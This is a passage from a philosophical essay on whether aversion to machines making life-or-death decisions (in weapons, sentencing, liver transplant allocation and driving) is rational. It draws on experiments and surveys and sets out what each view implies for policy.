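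For these reasons, Susienka defends a right to a human decision, which would entitle people to have a human make or review decisions about them in at least some high-stakes cases. Having someone sign off on a machine's answer may not be enough for her, because people under pressure to accept the answer will rarely overrule it. They can become what others have called "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they hardly control. She would leave the question of which cases the right covers to public debate. She would also let people choose an AI judge, for example if they have suffered from biased courts.

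Her argument is most convincing about how people should learn of a decision and who should take responsibility for it. A doctor could read a program's recommendation, check it against what she knows of the patient, adopt it as her own and tell him herself. If she is really free to reject it, she has made the decision and borne its weight, even if she nearly always agrees with the program. The case is harder if patients die because the doctor overrules a better program, since her willingness to bear the weight does little to make up for their deaths.

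### If the missing thing is consciousness

Haiden thinks these arguments often misidentify what machines lack. Critics say machines can't value human life, but he imagines a weapon whose highest goal is to protect human life. It would risk its own destruction to avoid killing anyone and would kill only to save other people. In one sense, it would value life more than a frightened soldier does. Haiden suspects critics would still object because the weapon wouldn't be conscious, so it couldn't feel the gravity of what it did or appreciate that its target has a point of view of his own.

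He therefore calls the problem "non-conscious on conscious violence". But he concludes that the most prominent arguments fail to show that such violence necessarily violates dignity. He thinks the real disagreement is about how we should express respect for conscious life, and that we need to settle it first. This position is close to Sparrow's appeal to convention.

A comparison with tumours supports Haiden's doubts. A tumour isn't conscious, and it kills conscious people without violating their dignity. If a lack of consciousness makes machines worse than tumours, it must be because people build machines and send them to kill. Any disrespect would then come from those people and depend on what they express by using a machine. An officer may well show contempt if she sends a robot because she can't be bothered to think about the enemy, but it is less clear that she does if she sends it because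 it will kill fewer people by mistake.

The philosopher Linda Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, considers both self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The rules about when someone may harm another person rely on rights and duties, and machines have neither. Eggert raises the possibility that letting machines decide whom to harm is inherently unjust, and also that we might be required to let them anyway. In the earlier example, machines killed 5 civilians and human soldiers killed 20. Even if everyone the machines killed suffered an additional wrong, someone would have to explain to the other civilians why avoiding that wrong was worth 15 more deaths. This would be easier to explain if human soldiers would have spared the 5, because using machines would then have led to their deaths as well as the additional wrong.

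### A machine that understood death

If a machine did come to understand death, it would answer some of these objections but not others:

| Argument | What the decider needs | Would understanding death be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | To recognise the target as a person | Perhaps, but not if the public still saw using it as contempt |
| Heyns | To appreciate what taking a life means | He thinks no machine could ever have this |
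| Skerker and colleagues | To grasp the value of life and act on duties | Yes, if it could also hold back for moral reasons |
| Leveringhaus | To be able to refuse | Only if it were free to disobey |
| Brennan-Marquez and Henderson | To be open to the same judgment | Only if it could also be a defendant |
| Susienka | To be a moral agent with duties to the person | Probably not, since it would lack human relationships |

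A machine that met all these conditions would be much less useful to an army or a court. Being able to act for the right reasons would also let it act for the wrong ones, so it could refuse an order out of spite as well as pity. If it valued its own existence in the way Skerker and colleagues require, its owners would also have to ask whether it would be right to send it into battle.

Builders would also struggle to know whether they had made a machine that understands what a death is. Skerker and colleagues allow that a machine might act just like a morally responsible agent without understanding anything. If so, two machine judges could reach the same verdicts and explain them in the same words, even if only one understood what an execution is. A defendant sentenced to death would get the same hearing and the same execution date from either judge.

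The difference may still matter, because people can suffer wrongs they never discover, as in Haiden's example of a partner's secret infidelity. But the unfaithful partner knows what he is doing, unlike a machine that understands nothing. If the machine's decision wrongs the defendant, responsibility must lie with the officials who had it decide his case. They may have taken great care to find out whether it understood, or they may never have asked.

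## Whether an emotional origin makes the aversion irrational

People can have good reasons to want a human to decide without being moved by those reasons. Someone who has never thought about option value or unchecked power may just be disturbed by the idea of a machine deciding whether she lives. If that feeling is the cause of her aversion, a critic can say the aversion should carry no weight.

### The debunking argument

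The critic's argument has four steps:

1. Fear, unease or dread causes people's aversion to automated life-or-death decisions.
2. These feelings don't track anything that makes one decider worse than another, such as a higher error rate or the lack of an appeal.
3. If the cause of a judgement doesn't track what matters, the judgement is unjustified.
4. The aversion therefore gives people no reason to prefer a human.

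Philosophers make similar arguments about other moral judgements. Many people think it is worse to ignore a dying child nearby than one far away. If distance alone explains the difference, and distance doesn't matter morally, then people are misjudging at least one of the two cases, but the argument doesn't show which. Similarly, if an irrelevant feeling explains why people rate machines below humans, they may be underrating machines or trusting humans too much. If they trust humans too much, they should hold human judges to a higher standard rather than lower the standard for machines.

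Emotion may not cause the aversion. Bigman and Gray measured people's beliefs about a machine's mind, not their fear. Dietvorst and Bartels found that an objection to maximising accounted for about half of the aversion to insurance algorithms. That objection is an opinion about how to make decisions, and a feeling may accompany it without having produced it.

### Whether the feeling responds to evidence

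Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the machine once they knew that it succeeded much more often than the doctor. Their aversion was therefore partly sensitive to relevant evidence, which it shouldn't be if it tracked nothing relevant. ACSH's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines*, a summary of these experiments, notes that the machine's expertise has to be explicit, and that even then the aversion "still lingers". *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found a similar limit. People who read about a more intelligent AI expected it to be more moral, but still not more moral than humans.

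The part of the aversion that lingers is harder to interpret. A patient who thinks having a human decide is worth ten percentage points of success will choose the doctor when both succeed 75% of the time, and the machine when its success rate rises to 95%. A patient with an irrational bias of the same size would make the same choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether someone is biased or is responding to something other than outcomes, such as a broken promise of a hearing. To find out, we have to ask what the feeling is about, and whether the machine really has the feature the person is reacting to.

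### When an emotion fits

In D'Arms and Jacobson's theory of fitting emotions, something is fearsome if it merits fear, whether or not it frightens anyone. A rubber snake frightens people without being fearsome. A gas leak that nobody can smell is fearsome even if everyone in the house is calm.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they also warn against what they call the moralistic fallacy, which is to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. A racist joke can be funny even if nobody ought to laugh at it. People make a similar mistake when they infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it is harmful to have. A hiker who meets a bear may be safest if she feels no fear, but the bear is still dangerous. Woods's argument that aversion to machines causes deaths is thus a good reason not to act on the aversion, and perhaps to try to lose it, but the deaths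 don't show that it misrepresents machines. Similarly, if dread of autonomous weapons led to a useful treaty, that benefit wouldn't show that the weapons were as dangerous as people thought.

An emotion's strength also has to fit its object. For most people, mild worry about a wasp is fitting but terror isn't. So fear of a machine supports choosing a human only if the machine merits more fear than the human does.

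By that test, greater fear of a machine is fitting if it makes more fatal mistakes, or if a hidden fault is likely enough to outweigh its better expected performance. It is hard to see how greater fear of Waymo's cars could be fitting on the city streets where they already operate, given their safety record there.

To feel helpless is to see your situation as one where nothing you do will help. The feeling fits a condemned prisoner's position when he has no recourse, whether a machine or a human judge decided his case. He would be less helpless before a machine that let him reopen the case than before a judge who refused to hear him.

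Resentment presents someone as having wronged you. If a machine is not a moral agent, it can't wrong anyone, and resenting it is like resenting the weather. But a defendant can fittingly resent the officials who promised him a hearing and then left his case to a program. If he directs his anger at the program instead, the anger may be fitting but aimed at the wrong target. D'Arms and Jacobson think that anger aims at retaliation. Jonas Olson doubts this in his review of their book, since angry parents don't usually want revenge on their children. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, though, being angry with a machine judge is especially frustrating, because there is nothing to retaliate against.

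A machine seems uncanny when it appears to have a mind but we believe that it has none. A judge like Maddox, who has a face and a voice, could provoke this feeling, but a risk score printed on a form hardly could. Even when the feeling arises, it is weak evidence about the quality of a decision, since an uncanny judge can be accurate. A court could also prevent the feeling by removing the face. That might be kinder to defendants, who would no longer be tempted to plead with a machine that can't be swayed.

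### Fear that outlasts the belief in danger

Some people are terrified of flying even though they know that a plane is much less likely to crash than a car. This is a problem for theories that treat fear as partly a judgement that one is in danger, because they imply that the nervous flyer believes both that she is safe and that she isn't. D'Arms and Jacobson instead describe fear as an urge to avoid threats by fleeing, freezing or fighting, and this urge can persist whatever she believes.

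When someone fears a flight she rightly believes is safe, her fear doesn't fit the danger. If aversion to automated decisions is like this, then the debunking argument works, and people should treat the aversion as a nuisance to manage.

In many cases, however, the person doesn't believe that she is safe. Myers and Everett's participants suspected that good advice from an AI was a fluke. Someone who suspects that a surgical program's good results are a fluke has a fear that agrees with her beliefs, like a passenger who thinks the airline has been faking its maintenance records. Whether her fear fits her situation depends on whether her suspicion is correct.

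Other people accept the figures and still object. We can test whether they are like the nervous flyer by asking if they would take a pill that removed the feeling. The flyer probably would. A defendant who thinks the state owes him a human hearing would refuse a pill that made him content with a machine judge, just as he would refuse one that made him content with a bribed jury. He doesn't see his aversion as something wrong with him. His refusal doesn't prove him right, since a bigot might also refuse a pill that removed his prejudice.

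D'Arms and Jacobson require more than a person's own approval. They argue that anger is sometimes fitting because our concern with other people's actions and motives is both "deep" and "wide". A concern is deep if we could not get rid of it, or could do so only at great loss, and wide if it shows up in many different commitments and habits that support one another. The wish to have a hearing may well pass this test. Children complain when a parent punishes them without listening, and so do employees whose manager fires them by text message. Dislike of machines as such looks shallower, at least if Simpson and Müller are right that people's horror of robots will fade as robots become familiar.

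Olson objects that xenophobia might pass the test too, and nobody should conclude that hostility to foreigners is fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson agree that critical reflection can undermine even a universal human tendency. Someone who wants to know whether her aversion is fitting therefore has to consider the arguments for and against letting machines decide, because the aversion's emotional origin by itself can't show whether it is fitting.

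### Afraid of the car and willing to ride in it

A 2018 survey of 1,233 people in Dublin suggests that people who fear machines can often still weigh other considerations. Respondents considered cars driven entirely by AI, with no passenger control. A large majority were worried, mostly about hackers, system failures, and collisions with cyclists, pedestrians and other cars. For each of these dangers, between 26% and 32% chose the highest level of worry.

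Respondents were then asked whether they would use such a car as their main way of getting around the city once it became available, and 39% said yes, 39% said no and 22% were neutral. Many also expected driverless cars to reduce accidents and save lives. These responses are consistent, because a person can picture a crash vividly and still think it less likely than before.

The researchers went too far in concluding that fear has very little effect on people's willingness to use these cars. Without the fear, many more than 39% might have said yes. Women were more worried than men and less willing to use the cars, which suggests that fear does have some effect. The sample was also young, with 44% of respondents aged 18 to 24, compared with 13% in the city's census. Still, the answers show that many people who fear a machine will accept it if they think the benefits are large enough. *A major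 new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) similarly reports that, across a wide range of uses of AI, perceived usefulness affected people's opinions more than fears about safety did.

The researchers also call the fears rational because people have reasons for them. Crashes, hacking and faulty software are real dangers, and fears of them could change with new evidence. But a fear of a real danger can still be out of proportion to it. In 2018 hardly anyone in Dublin could have known how these cars would perform, so strong worry was easier to justify then than it is for someone who has read Waymo's figures.

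The survey is less informative about courts and hospitals. A commuter gets a benefit for tolerating her fear, and she can take the bus whenever the fear becomes too much. A defendant gets no comparable benefit from a machine judge unless it is more likely than a human judge to acquit him if he is innocent.

### Distrust of people who calculate

Aversion to machines may also come from a distrust people already feel towards certain humans. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked participants about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants learned how other people had answered. Some would push the stranger because saving five lives is better than saving one, and others would refuse because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences.

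Participants then played a trust game. They received some money and could send any share of it to the other person, knowing that the experimenters would multiply whatever they sent and that the other person could return as much or as little as he liked. The researchers repeated the experiment with different dilemmas:

| Dilemma | Share sent to someone who would not kill | Share sent to someone who would |
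|---|---|---|
| Push a stranger off a footbridge to save five | 59% | 40% |
| Drop him through a trapdoor to save five | 67% | 56% |
| Divert the trolley onto a track with one worker to save five | 53% | 59% |
| Stab a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to torturers | 51% | 64% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for diverting the trolley. Myers and Everett say that later studies, including one in 22 countries, confirmed that people trust someone less for endorsing such sacrifices.

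People did not distrust the person who would divert the trolley, though he makes the same calculation as the one who would push the stranger, so they don't simply distrust calculation. Everett and colleagues think people mind when a decision-maker uses someone as a mere means or ignores his wishes. In another version of the soldier's dilemma, the soldier said whether he wanted to die. Participants put more trust in people who would do as he asked, and those people's reasons made little difference.

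An Oxford Martin School article by members of the research team applies these findings to machines, suggesting that people will distrust a machine's moral decisions, even ideal ones, because the machine reaches them by calculating. In the experiment, admitting difficulty in endorsing the sacrifice made people seem more moral, but it made no significant difference to how much money participants sent them. The article therefore overstates the finding when it reports that these people were trusted just as much as people who refused. A machine that expressed reluctance before condemning someone might likewise seem more moral without gaining much trust.

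### Whether the distrust makes sense for a machine

There is an obvious case for this distrust when it is directed at humans. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that he can't fully trust someone who weighs consequences, because that person might decide to break a rule in dealing with you. Everett and colleagues add that a dishonest person has a motive to avoid strict rules, since a flexible morality makes it easier to excuse cheating. However, they stress that they measured how trustworthy people seemed, not how trustworthy they were. Nobody has shown that people who would push the stranger are more likely to keep money entrusted to them.

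They also suggest that if our ancestors preferred to cooperate with people who kept to rules, those people would have done better and rule-based intuitions would have spread. This explanation is some of the strongest support for the debunking argument. A distrust that evolved to protect people from cheats would misfire on a transplant program, because the program can't benefit from diverting a liver or manipulating the figures. The hospital or insurer that owns it might profit, so a patient is right to ask who chose what the program maximises. But she should also ask who chose the instructions that a human panel follows.

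Some of the distrust is justified, because it has nothing to do with cheating. A patient may worry that whoever or whatever makes the decision would sacrifice her whenever doing so saved more people. She would be right about a machine built to maximise survival. The same worry would apply to a doctor who followed that policy, but not to a machine whose builders had forbidden it to sacrifice anyone.

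People may also distrust utilitarian decision-makers because they seem unpredictable. Myers and Everett cite research in which this distrust disappeared once the decision-makers seemed more predictable. A program that applies a published rule ought to seem predictable, but people don't always expect machines to be consistent. In one of Myers and Everett's studies, 189 people compared three advisers on whether a man should smother a crying baby to save others in hiding. One adviser always said no. Another said yes only when the number of people in hiding rose from five to a hundred, and a third said yes only when the man would use a pillow instead of his hand. Participants rated the adviser swayed by the pillow as the most likely to be an AI, and the one who always said no as the most trustworthy and the most likely to be human. If a machine did decide who dies on such irrelevant grounds,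 distrusting it would be rational. Testing it on pairs of cases that differ only in irrelevant details would show whether it does.

But people may not trust even a machine that reliably follows rules. Kidder, in *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?*, cites an experiment by Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz in which participants preferred a human with discretion to an algorithm that rigidly applied transparent fairness principles written by humans. Distrusting machines both for calculating and for sticking to rules is consistent, because people want a decider who will keep the rules that protect them but make an exception when a rule would hurt them for no good purpose. The participants who trusted the person willing to stab the soldier seem to have wanted something similar.

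Kidder argues that people distrust algorithms because trust depends partly on empathy. We judge whether someone will repay a loan partly by imagining their attitude towards us, and we trust a friend's advice more if she can see our situation as we do. We can't imagine being an algorithm, and we see no sign that it imagines being us. Kidder admits that empathy is an imperfect guide, because con artists can fake it and people empathise more readily with some groups than with others.

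Empathy is an indirect guide to how someone will treat us. We rely on it with people because we can rarely see how they behaved in hundreds of similar cases. If a patient can see how a program treated 10,000 patients like her, knowing that it lacks empathy adds little to what she can predict about her own treatment. The lack of empathy may still matter to her in itself, as it does to the philosophers who think that respect requires an understanding of death. That is a reason to feel wronged by the machine, but it gives her no reason to expect a worse decision.

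The distrust may be weaker than these arguments assume. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study comparing a warm chatbot with a competent one. Participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy in minor dilemmas, but in grave ones they credited the competent chatbot with more moral agency and emotional capacity, particularly when it recommended the greater good. People may therefore see a calculating machine as less cold when the stakes are high enough for careful calculation to seem responsible.

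### What dread consists of

Dread is the emotion most closely associated with new technologies. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose best-known paper is *Perception of risk* (1987), studied how ordinary people judge hazards such as nuclear power and flying. In this line of research, people rate each hazard on several qualities, and the ratings tend to fall into two groups, which researchers call dread and the unknown. Several of these qualities overlap with grounds for caution that don't depend on emotion:

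| Quality | Ground for caution | When it favours a human decider |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal consequences | Survival and finality | If the human's decisions lead to fewer wrongful deaths after any appeal |
| Catastrophic impact | Every copy of a program can share a fault | When one program decides for a whole population |
| Lack of control | Recourse | If the human allows more of it |
| Involuntary exposure | Consent | If people can refuse the human but not the machine |
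| Unknown to scientists | Hidden faults | Until enough testing rules them out |
| Unknown to the public | A person's own lack of evidence | Until someone publishes the record |
| The feeling of dread | None of its own | Never by itself |

So a person who says she dreads machine judges may be expressing several good reasons that she hasn't separated. Slovic's work was meant to help regulators understand such reactions, and a regulator who dismissed them all as panic would lose useful information. But the table also shows that dread can easily persist after the reasons for it are gone, since testing and publication can remove the unknowns without removing the feeling.

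Lack of control should probably be treated separately from dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied Slovic's kind of analysis to Americans' opinions of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread grouped together in all four cases, but in two of them lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate group. Diseases and vaccines are very different from automated decisions, but the result suggests that people's dislike of having no say is not always part of their fear.

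Research on AI also gives little support to the idea that a vague terror of catastrophe lies behind most objections to it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, lists loss of control among the public's main concerns, along with lost jobs and lost privacy. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to a summary by DIZH, a Swiss digitalisation initiative, participants worried more about immediate harms such as discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings. None of these studies covered a machine deciding whether the participant would live.

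A hospital could find out which parts of dread matter to its patients by publishing its program's track record, then letting patients contest their rankings, and measuring their aversion after each change. If aversion fell mostly after the first change, that would mean patients had mainly feared errors, whereas a fall after the second would mean they had minded having no say. Some patients would probably still want a human to decide after both changes, and the hospital would have to ask them why.

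## Whether the objection is to machines or to decisions without appeal

A patient who still wants a human to decide after her hospital has published its program's record and let her contest her ranking may well object to the machine itself. Most people never have to separate that objection from an objection to the missing appeal, because automated courts like the one in *Mercy* have neither a human judge nor an appeal. Comparing four cases separates them:

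| | With an appeal | Without an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides | Another court can overturn a judge's sentence | A judge's sentence takes effect at once |
| Machine decides | A court can overturn a program's sentence | A program's sentence takes effect at once |

Suppose all the deciders are equally accurate, and appeals catch the same share of errors whoever made them. The grounds for aversion then predict different orders of preference:

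| Ground | Predicted order |
|---|---|
| Survival | The two with an appeal tie for first, and the two without tie for last |
| Finality | The same, but only if the decision can't be undone |
| Autonomy | The same, even if appeals correct no errors on balance |
| Respect | The human with an appeal comes first, and the machine without one comes last |

A condemned defendant who wants to survive would prefer a system that allows appeals, because an appeal can only lower his chance of dying. But a patient near the top of a transplant list might prefer that nobody could appeal, since another patient's successful appeal could deprive her of the organ.

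The most revealing choice is between a human decision without an appeal and a machine decision with one. For the defendant, survival, finality and autonomy are all reasons to choose the machine. If defendants chose the human, the lives that appeals save would be lost, which was 12 of every 20 innocent people in the earlier example. Only respect could be a reason to choose the human, and that depends on who hears the appeal. Under Susienka's right to a human decision, a human may review a decision instead of making it, so a machine's sentence with a proper human appeal might satisfy her.

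### The robot court

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) came close to testing these four cases, but with a hearing in place of an appeal. In its first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about a man who loses a case. A human or an algorithm refuses him a refund for a camera, denies him bail on a drugs charge, or gives him the longest possible sentence for manslaughter. He either gets a chance to speak or doesn't, and the reasoning is either as easy to follow as a flowchart or too complex to describe simply. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and procedures with a human decider scored 0.47 points higher on average.

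A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58. The average ratings were:

| | With a hearing | Without a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.95 | 4.59 |
| Algorithm | 4.30 | 4.08 |

People rated decisions made by a human without a hearing above decisions made by an algorithm with one. Respect could explain that ranking, but so could simple prejudice against machines.

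Reasoning that was easy to follow raised fairness ratings by about as much as a hearing did, so an algorithm that offered both seemed about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", but the gap closes only because the algorithm's court offers something the human's court lacks. When both courts held a hearing, the gap was 0.65 points, compared with about 0.5 when neither did, and the difference between those gaps could easily be due to chance.

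Much of the remaining gap may come from doubts about accuracy rather than an objection to machines as such. Participants had read that both deciders could predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy", yet they still thought the algorithm was wrong more often. In a mediation analysis, this belief accounted for 29% of the gap, and a belief that the algorithm was less thorough accounted for another 27%. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and doubts about whether he had a say accounted for only 2%. About 30% of the gap was unexplained. However, participants rated fairness first, so judging the algorithm unfair might have led them to rate its accuracy lower too.

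The gap was not significantly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera, which is some evidence that people don't object more as the stakes rise. But none of the cases put a life at stake, and participants were judging what happened to someone else. People who face punishment themselves may see it differently. In an experiment with human and automated punishers, people who had broken a rule preferred the algorithm when their violation was serious and the penalty uncertain. They thought the two were about equally fair, except that a human who chose a lighter penalty seemed fairer.

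### When a glance from a human is enough

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people that included a court in which a human considers an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. Participants considered this court as fair as a purely human one. Whether the human reviewed the case thoroughly or only briefly, a variation described in NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, made no difference. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judging closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

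This result counts against the view that the public shares the philosophers' reasons for wanting a human involved. A judge who barely looks at a recommendation doesn't bear the weight of the decision in the way Susienka describes. People may assume that even a quick look would catch a serious mistake, or they may find a human's presence reassuring. Courts could exploit this by "human-washing" a bad algorithm, according to the study.

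Job applicants show a similar pattern. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems, eight times each. Each system had a random mix of features, so the researchers could measure how much each one raised the chance that people would choose a system:

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
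|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent check for bias | 6.8 |

A human final decision was worth more than an appeal, the same order as in the robot court. But if these effects simply add up, a machine with an appeal, an explanation and the option of a human from the start would score higher (41.3 points) than a human with none of these (27.2). So most applicants' preference for a human doesn't seem to be absolute.

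In some of the systems, the AI screened out some applicants and a human judged only the rest. Applicants still valued this arrangement almost as much as one where a human decided every case with the AI's advice (25.7 points against 28.7).

### Whether people want appeals to catch errors

Wang and colleagues also tested why people want an appeal. Applicants valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3 percentage points. If applicants valued appeals only for correcting errors, they should have valued them much more at the 30% rate, when three times as many qualified applicants need one.

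That fits autonomy better than survival or finality, since a say in the decision can be worth having however often the system errs. But applicants may have expected a company with a bad system to run bad appeals too, and Wang and colleagues can't rule this out. A rejected applicant can also apply elsewhere, so he would probably care much less than someone facing execution about whether his appeal could correct a mistake.

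### The score that ranks liver patients

In the United Kingdom, a calculation helps decide which patients get a donated liver. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a new system started on 20 March 2018 that offers livers from brain-dead donors mainly to named patients. Most patients' place in the queue depends on their Transplant Benefit Score. A surgeon can turn down a liver but doesn't choose who gets the first offer.

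Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind the score. One predicts a patient's survival on the waiting list and the other her survival after a transplant. The score combines them to estimate what she would gain:

benefit = expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one.

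The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient, including her age and how ill she is, and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*.

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need, so a patient's chances depended partly on where she lived. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to centres under the older arrangement.

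Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the score redirected livers from younger patients to older ones, evened out death rates across age groups and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. On survival grounds, older patients therefore have reason to prefer the score and younger patients the system it replaced, although according to agediscrimination.info, younger patients waited longer under that system too.

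A younger patient's complaint may be about what the score counts. Suppose a 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and ten with one, while a 30-year-old would live three years without and forty with. The transplant gives the older patient 9 more years and the younger one 37. But if a score counts only the next five years, the older patient gains 4 and the younger one 2. A panel of surgeons with the same instructions would also put the older patient first, so replacing the program with surgeons wouldn't help the younger one unless the instructions changed.

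The score also ranks patients with primary liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argue in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that some of its results are implausible and that patients and doctors should be able to understand the basis for such decisions. These objections to poor predictions and hidden reasoning can also apply to surgeons.

### What a liver patient can contest

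PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* told patients on the list that they were due to receive a letter explaining the score when it was introduced. A letter gives a patient notice but no means of changing the result. She can point out that a blood test is out of date, but correcting her record doesn't challenge how much weight the formula gives her age.

Patients who don't meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list have more recourse. Their doctors can appeal to a national panel of specialists from the seven transplant centres, and four centres have to vote in favour. Between 2011 and 2020, the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals. In the most urgent cases the centres had to respond within 12 hours, and the panel approved 52 of the 56 such appeals for adults. Of the 19 adults it turned down, 12 had cancer. Among the 95 adults who received a transplant after a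 successful appeal, 98% were alive a year later.

So an appeal can work even when a patient may die within days. But winning the appeal only gets her onto the list, where the usual rules decide who is offered a liver. An appeal against the ranking would be harder to run fairly, because moving one patient up moves others down, and those patients would want to be heard too.

### Whether human judges supply what machines lack

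In *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020), Thomsen reviews the common objections to letting software set criminal sentences. He imagines a program written by hand from a theory of just punishment, because a program trained on past sentences would repeat their injustices. Critics say such software would invade privacy, hide its reasoning and discriminate against minorities. Thomsen replies that it would need no more facts about an offender than a judge does. Anyone could read its published rules, and like Woods, he points out that human reasoning is hidden too. He also argues that if a rule about previous convictions falls hardest on poor defendants, it does so whether a judge or a program applies it.

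These replies are good defenses of the program Thomsen imagines, but not all of them apply to software that learns from old cases. Lopes (2025) argues that bias is not equally troubling in humans and machines, because AI can damage people's perception of a fair trial in ways that human judges don't. That gives courts a reason to worry about public trust, but it doesn't show that a defendant would get a worse decision.

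Thomsen worries that politicians would write the program to please voters who want harsh punishment, and that no judge would be left to soften the sentences. A human judge does add something valuable here. But a judge bound by a mandatory sentence can't soften it either. The mandatory death penalty that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in 1976 had the same fault, though it involved no software.

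Thomsen also suggests how a program could handle disagreement about what offenders deserve. Suppose three theories recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison, and we think they have a 45%, 30% and 25% chance of being correct. In the simplest version, the program would impose the weighted average, about 101 days. Averaging can't work for execution, because nobody can impose part of a death sentence. A human judge who is unsure which theory is correct has the same problem.

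### The judge who always follows the software

Suppose a judge hands down whatever sentence a program recommends, and the program is exactly as good as a careful human. The sentences are no less accurate, but they seem to lack the community's condemnation, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought punishment expresses. A longer sentence normally signals that the crime was worse, but this judge has formed no view of the crime. He can answer for using the program, but not for the reasons behind any particular sentence, so it is hard to see how he could be condemning anyone.

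However, the person who condemns doesn't have to be the judge. Public officials could decide that certain crimes deserve longer sentences, write a program that applies their decision, and explain it openly. The sentences would then express a judgment the officials made on the public's behalf. It would be different if a private company trained the program and nobody could say why it treated one crime as worse than another. The objection would then be to sentencing that no public official controls, and it would also apply to a judge who copied a friend's opinions.

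Condemnation also matters more to victims and the public than to the person condemned. A defendant might reasonably care more that his sentence was correct than that anyone meant it. The argument does not apply to a liver patient or a pedestrian, since nobody is condemning them.

### A wrong that nobody else can see

In The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a different problem for the objection that killing by machine violates dignity. He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or under remote control. If two identical drones of this kind each killed a soldier, one under an operator's control and the other on its own, the deaths would look the same to the soldiers' families and the rest of the world, and only whoever chose each drone's mode would know which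 death, according to the objection, had violated a soldier's dignity.

Baker accepts that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, but he finds it an uncomfortable basis for regulating war, where the rules mostly aim to reduce physical harm. An army could partly solve the practical problem by recording the switch's position and letting investigators see the record. Even then, the families would have to read the record to learn whether they had this additional complaint.

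### Which objections are left

One way to sort the objections is to look for a human decider who would deserve the same complaint:

| Complaint about a machine | Human who would deserve it too |
|---|---|
| Nobody can overturn its decision | A judge whose sentence takes effect at once |
| It gives no reasons | A jury that convicts without explaining why |
| It can't soften a harsh rule | A judge bound by a mandatory sentence |
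| It pursues the wrong goal | A surgeon who counts only the next five years |
| Nobody considered the case | A judge who always follows the software |
| It can't understand what a death is | Hardly anyone |
| It could never be in the defendant's place | No one |

The first five objections are to bad procedure. They can still be decisive against a particular machine, and people have good reason to raise them if the available machines tend to have these faults. But someone who raises only these objections should accept a machine with none of the faults and reject a human decision-maker with all of them.

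The last two still hold in the matched comparison, and both are based on respect. They are strongest when no human considers the case at any stage. If a judge hears an appeal before the execution, with enough time and real power to overturn the sentence, then someone who knows what death is and could stand trial herself has considered whether the defendant should die. Anyone who still objects has to explain why a human must make the first decision as well as the last.

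## What each view implies for automated decisions

One defendant may accept a machine's verdict if a human court can overturn it, while another may insist that a human decide from the start. Whether a legislature should grant either demand depends on which grounds for aversion it accepts. It can't apply one rule everywhere, because a ship under missile attack usually has no time for the kind of review that is possible in court.

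### Weapons, courts, hospitals and roads

| View | Weapons | Punishment | Medical allocation | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion is a costly bias | Allow if fewer people die wrongly | Use whichever judge errs less | Use whichever ranking saves more patients | Encourage safer cars |
| Survival | Allow if civilians are safer than with soldiers | Allow if innocent defendants are safer | No single answer, since one patient's organ is another's loss | Allow after testing |
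| Finality | Require a pause if waiting saves lives on balance | Forbid execution without an appeal | Check the data before an organ arrives | Test before release, since nobody can appeal |
| Autonomy | Put the operators under public control | Require a way to contest the verdict | Require published criteria and records that patients can correct | Let people choose not to ride |
| Respect | Forbid attacks on people, or allow them only for large humanitarian gains | Require a human judge, or at least a human appeal | Require a doctor to adopt and explain the decision | Little objection |

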